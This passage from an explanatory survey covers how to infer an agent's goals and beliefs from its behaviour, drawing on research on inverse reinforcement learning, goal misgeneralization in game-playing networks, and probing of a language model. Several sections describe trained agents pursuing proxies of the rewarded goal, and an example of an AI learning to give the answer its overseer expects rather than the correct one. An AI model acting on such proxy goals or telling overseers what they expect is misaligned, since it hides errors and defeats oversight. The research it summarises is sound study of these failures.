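Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account of a human being is longer than the empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include a judgment about what is rational, though people disagree about that and some change their minds when someone argues with them. So the account contains information about both the shopper and whoever is judging the shopper. This part of the case rests on examples, and they call it a conjecture, but the argument from reversal doesn't depend on it.

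Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard empty splits but allow mixtures of them that are no more sensible.

### Assuming a planner

People judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. For example, viewers of the food-truck animations assumed that the student would rather not walk further than he had to.

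Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the agent is a softmax planner, which chooses better options more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the explanation that a mouse heading for cheese hates it and plans badly. But it also treats mistakes as random, so it doesn't fit the many human mistakes that are systematic.

Suppose a woman values a reward at its size divided by (1 + *t*), where *t* is her wait in minutes. Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. She sets off for a café where lunch is worth 8 to her without a wait. Two minutes before reaching it, she passes a shop that sells doughnuts worth 5 without a wait. Five minutes before the shop, the doughnut is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and lunch is worth 8/8, or 1, so she intends to have lunch. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and lunch only 8/3, or 2.67, so she goes in. She does this 20 days in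 a row.

An observer who assumes steady discounting and a 5% chance of a slip would have to believe in 20 slips in a row to maintain that she prefers lunch. The chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁶. The observer will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting has another explanation, and can test it by asking her to order before she leaves. If she discounts hyperbolically, she will order lunch. If she simply likes doughnuts better, she will order a doughnut. (Which of the two she "really" wants is harder to say, since both valuations are hers.)

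Armstrong and Mindermann credit Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman with showing that an agent's repeated mistakes mislead methods that treat mistakes as random noise. The method Evans and his colleagues propose infers an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. It can therefore attribute a bad choice to a bias instead of a strange taste. The method depends on the agent's actual bias being among those it considers, and considering more biases gives every action more possible explanations.

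### Learning the planner

A researcher could try to learn how people plan from tasks where their goals are already clear, instead of listing their biases. If the reward is known, the researcher can infer the planner from behaviour, then hold that planner fixed and infer rewards in other tasks. One trial with a mouse that is known to want cheese would be enough to reject the perverse planner.

Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another possible starting assumption, that the agent is close to noisily rational. Under this assumption, a program begins with a softmax planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. They call this a promising first try.

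Both approaches need information from outside the behaviour being explained. Someone has to specify the rewards in the training tasks, and they can get these wrong even in a simple experiment, since the people who were full may have been saving their snacks for later. The learned planner also has to apply to other tasks. A person who plans carefully with small sums in a laboratory may not plan the same way for a pension.

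### A small mistake about patience

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They derive exactly how far an agent can depart from each standard planning model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

A mistake about noise can be fairly mild. Villin and colleagues found that it makes the whole recovered reward too large or too small. A mistake about the discount factor, however, can change what the agent seems to want.

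In the two-room example, suppose now that the rival reward is the true one, so the agent gets −8 for entering the room on the right and 1 for every later step inside. It still goes right 73% of the time. The observer knows the reward for each later step but must guess the discount factor to infer the reward for entering.

| Discount factor assumed | Worth of later steps | Inferred reward for entering |
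|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 9 | −8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −18 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −98 |

The prediction is 73% in every row. Raising the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the inferred dislike of entering, while an observer who assumes 0.5 infers no dislike at all. If the room then empties after one step, that observer values going right at 0 + 0.5 and predicts a 62% chance that the agent will go right, when the actual chance is less than 0.1%.

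Skalse and Abate report that experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in inferred rewards when the assumed planner was wrong, and smaller errors when it was more accurate. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options the agent had can sometimes lead to catastrophic errors in the inference. For example, someone who eats plain rice every day may love it or may have nothing else in the house.

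### The same act under different beliefs

Unknown beliefs can make an agent's goal as hard to infer as unknown biases can. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

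A card player who calls Bob's bet may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These goals are opposites, but her call is rational under either. An observer could tell which goal she had by later watching how she played when she knew Bob's cards. Inspecting the algorithm in her brain might also settle it, but only if the observer knew that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represented that.

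Treating the agent's beliefs as unknown adds many more unknowns. In the grid of 100 squares, the policy's 300 independent numbers were already too few to determine the 400 rewards. By Rawat and Rust's count, the agent's beliefs about where each move leads add 40,000 unknown probabilities, and the discount factor adds one more unknown. Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

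### When correct beliefs are not enough

Bellot and colleagues similarly assume that their medical AI's beliefs about the effects of each treatment match what happens in the conditions where it learned. They call this assumption *grounding*. Even so, an observer who knows the AI's goal can't predict its choice once a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a fixed level.

The calculation uses five equally common kinds of patient, two of which already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. The table shows whether each treatment works, with A first and B second.

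| Kind | Already at that pressure? | Without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | works / fails | works / fails | works / fails |
| 2 | No | works / fails | fails / fails | fails / works |
| 3 | No | fails / works | works / fails | fails / works |
| 4 | Yes | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | No | fails / fails | works / fails | fails / works |
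| Success rate | | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.8 |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, so the AI would prefer A whichever model it had learned. With the drug, they still agree about kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure hasn't changed. They disagree about the other three kinds because no record shows how these patients respond at the new pressure. The AI will choose A if it uses model 1 and B if it uses model 2.

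Other models also fit the records, and Bellot and colleagues work out the extremes. Among all patients, A is sure to work for 40% (kinds 1 and 4) and B for 20% (kind 4). For the remaining 60%, either A or B could work or fail. In the worst case for A, it fails for all of that 60% and B works for all of them. A's success rate is then 0.4 and B's is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which gives A's bound of −0.4. In the worst case for B, A works for everyone and B still works for only 20%, which gives B's bound of −0.8. As far as the observer can tell, the AI could believe that A's advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. That range includes both signs, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

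The main theorem generalises this. An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative at its worst would still be better than that decision at its best. Otherwise, there are two internal models that fit all the records, and the decision is good under only one of them. The theorem assumes that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, that it is grounded, and that the observer knows what it is maximising. It also assumes that the records cover every decision and that the observer knows exactly what the new conditions fix.

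Prediction becomes possible when the change affects few patients. Suppose 90 patients in 100 already have the blood pressure that the drug produces, and A works for 80 of those 90 and B for 50. With everyone on the drug, A works for at least 80 in 100 and B for at most 60, since the other 10 patients can add at most 10 successes. A is therefore the better treatment in every model that fits the records. Records from further experiments can also help, by showing what happens in conditions the observer would otherwise have to guess about.

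Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the bounds widened from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. If the AI has its own notion of a patient's progress, and that notion is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded marker is favourable, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but neither it nor the observer knows what, no past behaviour rules out any decision.

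Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even when conditions stay the same. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, because there is always a model that fits the behaviour and in which the decisions are fair.

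This can mislead anyone inferring the AI's goals. Suppose the observer assumes model 1, but the AI uses model 2 and prescribes B. Under model 1, the AI has chosen a treatment with a success rate of 0.2 over one with 0.8, so the observer may conclude that it no longer aims to help patients recover.

### Tennis players who want to win

One remedy is to hold the goal fixed and infer the beliefs. This makes sense when the goal is hardly in doubt, as with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) sets the reward at 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. It examines whether players aimed their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

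A tennis player who is serving well mixes the three serve directions to stay unpredictable, and each should then offer the same chance of winning the point. Otherwise the server could gain by using the best one more. Anderson and colleagues examined ten pairings of former world number ones, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, and in nine of them rejected the hypothesis that the chances were equal. They calculated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by choosing directions better, as long as Djokovic didn't notice and adapt.

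Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their own allowance for "muscle memory", the effect of recent serves on the next one. When they left out that allowance, their test found unequal chances in only two of the ten pairings.

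If the players want to win and are choosing badly, they may be wrong about their chances or bad at planning. Anderson and colleagues therefore inferred the beliefs that would make the players' choices sensible under three different planners. One maximises the chance of winning the whole game, another the current point and another the current serve. The beliefs are about two probabilities: that a serve lands in, and that the server wins the rally if it does. Estimating both for three serve directions in each of a game's 298 possible situations would require 1,788 probabilities, far too many for the 100 to 200 games typically available for a pairing. The researchers reduced them to 32 parameters by assuming that similar situations have similar probabilities.

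The inferred beliefs depended on the planner. The table gives the percentage of service games the server won, followed by the percentage the inferred beliefs imply.

| Server and receiver | Actual | If planning for the point | If planning for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72 | 72 | 58 |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87 | 85 | 72 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83 | 85 | 80 |

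Most of the tennis players must be strangely pessimistic if they plan for the whole game, but their beliefs are much closer to the truth if they plan only for the current point. Anderson and colleagues scored the inferred beliefs on how well they predicted the results of serves as well as their directions, so predictive fit helped to choose between the two models of planning. The whole-game model did best in only one pairing, Djokovic serving to Nadal. The researchers conclude that the players' main weakness is mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning.

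That conclusion depends on the reward. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses the same public database to examine how much risk players take with their serves. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often. Many players serve more cautiously than they should if they care only about winning the point. Dupuy assumes that they maximise perfectly and lets the reward vary, so that a point won in a rally may be worth more to them than one won by an unreturned serve. On this reading, 119 of 151 players enjoy winning by rallies, although the preference was statistically significant for only 76. Dupuy estimates that without this preference they would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points, worth an extra $33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open.

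A player who overestimates how often a risky serve will miss would serve just as cautiously as one who likes rallies. Dupuy points out that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies, though servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. Players who like rallies would train that way, but so would players who overestimate the importance of rallies.

Asking players what they intend doesn't necessarily help. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players named targets that were too aggressive for their accuracy, but their serves then centred on safer spots, much closer to the best ones. An observer would think the players reckless based on their stated targets but nearly optimal based on their serves.

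A better test would be to show cautious servers accurate figures for their own risky serves. Those who had misjudged the odds should start taking more risks if they believe the figures, while those who are cautious because they like rallies should keep serving as before.

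## Game-playing networks that learned a different goal from the one rewarded

Researchers who train a neural network to play a video game write the reward function, so the obvious guess is that the network's goal is whatever earned it reward. In several games, this guess fitted nearly everything the network did in training but failed to predict its behavior when the researchers rearranged the levels.

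### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well trained programs cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with monsters, lava and other obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level. The coin is the only source of reward.

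In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 such levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The networks learned to reach the end of the level competently.

The goal "get the coin" would have predicted this behaviour almost perfectly, including the dodging of monsters on the way. But a player who wanted to reach the wall at the end, or just to move right, would also have to dodge the monsters, and would make the same moves in every training level. Touching the coin also ended the level, so no training run could show whether the network would have kept going.

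The observer of the mouse in the corridor had only the mouse's behaviour and some background knowledge of mice. Here the observer also knows that the researchers rewarded the network only for getting the coin, which seems a strong reason to think the coin is its goal.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The networks generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

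### Coins collected by accident

Counting coins is a poor way to measure whether a network is seeking the coin, because a network that ignores the coin often runs into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested their network on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together collected the coin in 55.5% of levels.

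With so many levels, a gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance. But Armstrong and colleagues think the network may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, though the coin was visible behind it.

A fairer comparison tests the same network with the coin visible and invisible, so that its skills don't differ between conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using CoinRun networks they had trained themselves. The networks earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were evidently hitting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their networks missed the coin a little less often than a player that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted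 them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the networks became much more likely to go for it in the test, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and their networks then went for the coin wherever it was.

The 2% result also shows that an overall score may reveal little about a goal. In such a training set, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same route on at least 98% of the levels. The shares of levels on which each goal correctly predicts the network's route can therefore differ by at most two percentage points, however much data there is.

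### Through the wall

The tests with a moved coin were strong evidence against the goal "get the coin", but they left at least two other possibilities. The networks might have been heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by making the end wall permeable. A network that was heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had even a 2.6% chance of stopping each time, it would pass through 114 times without stopping less than once in 20.

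This result favours "move right", but "get as far right as the map allows" also predicts it. So does a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles, with no goal behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a formal measure of whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains behaviour, but they applied it to a small grid world, not to CoinRun.

They also looked inside the network. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. Training makes the actor more likely to choose moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. The critic's estimates seem like a natural place to look for the network's goal. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable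 wall, the estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training.

An observer who treated the critic's estimates as the network's goal would therefore have wrongly predicted, in all 114 cases, that the network would stop at the wall. The critic and the actor had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could misdirect the actor even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

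### Following a guide who is wrong

The CoinRun networks received no signal during a level that they had missed anything. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the agent continued the same behavior even though its observations showed that it was losing reward.

The agent, which another team had already trained, moves around a simulated 3D world with five coloured spheres. It gets a reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and a penalty for each wrong visit. The order changes between episodes, and the agent isn't given it in advance. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent then continued from memory.

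Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, still navigating skilfully around obstacles, but collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down. This time it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary loss of competence.

The goal "follow the partner" predicts this behaviour. The intended goal, "visit the spheres in the right order", also predicts it if the agent had a fixed belief that partners know the way and so didn't learn from the penalties. The agent might have had that belief, since every partner in training had been reliable. As with the poker player who called Bob's bet, one act fits two combinations of goal and belief. To tell them apart, a researcher could show the agent the correct order while the bad partner was present.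 An agent with the intended goal and a mistaken belief about partners should then leave the partner, provided it can understand the display.

Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. They call an agent's behaviour in some setting consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well there. They don't require the agent to represent the goal internally, and they accept that the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals.

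### A network that goes for the cheese most of the time

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the network later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. Networks trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

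Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The network always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the start to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The two routes usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*.

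The researchers ran the network in 10,000 new mazes with the cheese in random places. They discarded mazes where the network had no choice to make or the cheese was in its old region, leaving 5,239. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Accidents explained such successes in CoinRun, but they can't easily explain them here, because the network has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

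Features of the maze help to predict when the network will miss the cheese, so a modeller who concludes that it wants the cheese can't explain the misses as pure noise. Mini and colleagues tested 11 features and found three with a stable effect. They used these in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, here the probability that the network would reach the cheese. The regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it. Its error rate of 17.6% is over a third lower than the 28.6% from always predicting "cheese".

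| Feature of the maze | Effect of a larger distance | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner | Cheese less likely | 75.9% |
| Number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | Cheese less likely | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | Cheese less likely | 81.7% |

The effect of the number of steps is unsurprising, since an agent that discounts later rewards will care less about distant cheese. But an agent that only wanted cheese would have no reason to prefer cheese near the top-right corner, and closeness to that corner matters most to the regression's accuracy. The network evidently still responds to where the cheese was during training.

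The third feature, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is odder. The network can't walk through walls, so this distance shouldn't matter to an agent that plans well once the number of steps is known. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Removing the feature lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also fitted the regression to 13 networks, including this one, trained with regions of different sizes. The other two features had effects in the same direction in all 13, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

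### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which. A single reward function might also explain this behavior. Like Amin and Singh's agent with two rewarding squares, a maze agent that got some reward from cheese and some from the corner would turn aside for nearby cheese.

An agent that trades off two rewards, the cheese and the corner, should also choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther away. Mini and colleagues found that the distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the network's choice no better than always guessing "cheese", whether they measured it in steps or in a straight line. This is evidence against a simple trade-off, but it isn't decisive, because a feature that predicts nothing alone can still matter when other features are held constant. A direct test would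 be to lengthen only the route from the decision square to the corner and check whether the network chooses the cheese more often.

Even saying that the network has two goals may be too simple. In some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and in others it heads towards the corner but stops before reaching it.

Shah and colleagues describe another network whose behaviour did not fully match either of two goals. It collected apples for reward in a world with monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields to apples" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both described its behaviour well. When they let it play for 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though somewhat fewer than a network that always preferred shields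 would have. Networks trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like networks trained on 200-step episodes.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

To find out how the maze network uses the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at its internal workings. The network processes an image of the maze in stages. About halfway through, it holds 32,768 numbers, called *activations*, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16, called *channels*. Each activation corresponds roughly to a part of the maze.

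First, the researchers moved the cheese within the same maze and looked at how the channels' activations changed. In 11 of the 128 channels, a patch of high activations moved with the cheese.

A channel might track the cheese without affecting what the network does. To test this, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the network act as if the cheese were in that other place. In 200 mazes, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed 11% of the time with cheese in the same place and 40% of the time with cheese elsewhere. Cheese in a new place often calls for the same move, so the second figure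 should be below 100%. The changes with cheese in the same place suggest that the channels also carry other information.

Mini and colleagues found a weaker effect when they averaged the change in the network's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the channels that seemed to track the cheese, the average change was 0.88% with cheese in the same place and 1.26% with cheese in a random place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese's location therefore made a small difference, and only in the channels that seemed to track it.

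Next, they edited the network directly. They removed the cheese from the maze, chose a target square, and set the single matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand. The rest of the network then ran as usual. The network often went towards the target, although they had changed only one of 32,768 numbers. It didn't always go there, just as it doesn't always go to real cheese.

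The researchers measured success as the network's average probability of taking each correct step on the direct route to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those rates, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach by any method.

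The edits show that information about the cheese, held in particular channels, helps cause the network's choices, whereas the regression shows only a correlation between those choices and the cheese's position. An observer can also use the edits to predict what the network would do in situations that never occur in the game, such as a maze where it detects cheese in an empty square.

These results don't show that the researchers changed the network's goal. High activation in channel 55 may simply signal to the rest of the network that there is cheese at that spot. In that case, the edit changes something like a belief, not the desire for cheese, as when an experimenter misleads a mouse about where its cheese is. Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze, took the difference, and subtracted it while the network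 ran. The network then mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it acted just as it did when the cheese wasn't there. Adding the difference instead didn't make it seek cheese any more than before. The subtraction also worked in a second maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the difference probably stops the network from seeing cheese at one location.

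The researchers found no matching set of channels for the corner. They could make the network more likely to head for the top right by adding a similar difference in activations between two mazes, one of which had a reachable square further up. Subtracting that difference did not make the network less likely to go there. Its tendency to head for the corner may therefore not come from a stored location.

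### When training cannot separate two goals

Training adjusts a network only according to the reward it earns in the training levels. If two goals call for the same behavior in all of those levels, training can't separate them, and neither can observing the network there.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if both have exactly the same best policies under all the conditions used in training. The second goal *diverges substantially* from the first if, under some other conditions, every policy that is best for the second does very badly on the first. Friedl and colleagues prove that when both hold, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal outside training.

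In training, an agent that always does what is best for the second goal also does what is best for the first, so it earns full reward and gives the method no basis for rejecting it. Under the new conditions, it performs badly on the first goal.

When the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, a network that gets it could be pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, when the cheese is always in the top-right 5-by-5 squares of the maze, a network that gets it could be pursuing the cheese, or going to that region and then taking whatever cheese is there. These mazes do distinguish pursuing the cheese from going to the exact corner, because a network that went straight to the corner would often miss the cheese.

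Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes on the training code, the AI may learn to give the answer the engineer would give instead of the correct one. The two can't be told apart until the AI sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

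The theorem shows what may happen but doesn't give a probability. Real training methods produce some successful agents more readily than others, and much depends on which goal a network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend to learn goals that depend on simpler features, or that are achieved more often than the intended goal.

In a game of keys and chests, a network earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the network's reward depended mainly on collecting keys. The test reversed that ratio. The network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

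In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted the network to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between those goals.

### Searching for the levels that matter

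Adding a few varied levels worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew what to vary, but a developer may not know.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose a training method that looks for such levels automatically. They first prove that ordinary training can fail even when the environment isn't strictly ambiguous. Suppose that total reward in a maze always lies between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A network that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less than the best possible score, so training that stops within 0.01 of that score may produce this network. Now suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 99% of the mazes where people use the network, and that going to the corner in each of those earns over 0.9 less than the best possible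 reward. The same network then averages over 0.89 less than the best possible score.

Their alternative uses *regret*, which is the highest possible reward in a level minus the reward the network earns there. A second program, the adversary, picks the training levels where the network's regret is highest. If the network ignores the cheese, its regret is highest when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary places the cheese there. The adversary can do this without information about which wrong goal the network has.

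The guarantee follows from the definition. A network whose input identifies the level could in principle do as well as possible in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the network's regret is at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall.

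In their experiments with grid worlds, networks trained on randomly chosen levels learned the wrong goal. Networks trained with existing regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced methods did better, but none was reliable in every case. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes one weakness of this kind of training. In some levels no network can avoid a certain amount of regret, for example because the level hides something the network needs to know. Once the network's regret is no higher than that amount in any level, the adversary that picks the training levels keeps choosing ones where the network can't improve, and learning stalls even though the network could still do better in others. Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that lets the network keep learning in this situation.

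The approach also needs a simulator that can produce levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and a reward function that is correct in those levels. Both are easy to provide in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual cases, and the adversary would then train the network on the incorrect rewards.

Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun network explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward or other indication of whether it had succeeded. Their method then compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between the two by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the network collected the coin in 71.7% of the test levels. A version that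 used the average of the two rewards, without a human choice, collected it in 65.4%, compared with 59.1% for the original network.

The method belongs to Aligned AI, the company where two of the researchers worked, and the paper doesn't describe how the method arrives at its candidates. In this case it had only two candidates, one of which was correct. If neither had been the coin, the person choosing between the pictures could only have picked the better of two wrong answers.

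## Language models whose behaviour fits several motives

When a user gives a language model a goal in words, the obvious guess is that the model is pursuing that goal, and this guess usually predicts its behaviour well. But like the coin in CoinRun, the requested goal may fit nearly everything the model does and still leave out some of its motives.

Arghal and colleagues looked for such a gap in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model had to move through square grids, written as text, to reach a goal square. On the smallest grids, seven squares a side, 97% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. The model did about equally well on all of these versions, whereas one that merely favoured a direction or corner would have done worse on some,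 as the CoinRun networks did when the coin moved.

### A key that opens nothing

Next, the researchers put a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

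So "wants the goal square" predicts about 97 moves in 100, and the misses have a pattern that this goal doesn't explain. Some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance, which makes another of their grids more informative. It had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. A model that ignored the key should have taken that route about half the time, but this one collected the key in 67% of runs. (It also reached the goal a little less often than in the same grid without a key, 71.4% against 75.5%, but with about 100 runs of each that gap could easily be chance.)

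The model might have a slight desire for keys. It might want only the goal square but believe that a key could be useful. Or it might pick up keys by reflex, because keys go with progress in many of the games described in its training text. Arghal and colleagues favour this last kind of explanation. One way to test it would be to tell the model that the key does nothing. A mistaken belief should then disappear, while a desire or a reflex should persist.

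### Reading the map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs in its activations. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to use the activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. It was right about 70% of the time. It often missed walls and tended to spread the goal and the agent over neighbouring squares, but its best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even on 15-by-15 grids. A second kind of probe decoded the model's next move from its activations. It was right 42% of the time using activations recorded before the model reasoned about the problem and 66% using those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing.

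The researchers then found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Many apparent departures from the goal may therefore be errors about where things are, like those of the mouse that runs to where its cheese used to be. The figure is rough, because a wrong move can be right on an inaccurate map by luck, and some of the map's errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

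Decoding the goal square's location doesn't show that the model is trying to reach that square. The same probe also located walls, which nobody thinks were the model's goal. The prompt states where the goal square is, so any model that has processed the prompt might carry that information, including one trying to avoid the square.

Better evidence would be that the information drives the model's choices. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either across the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them across the text of the grid is close to showing the model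 a different grid. In the maze network, by contrast, changing one number was often enough to redirect it. Even an edit that precise would change the language model's representation of where the goal square is, which is closer to a belief than a desire.

### Unwilling or unable

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this measure:

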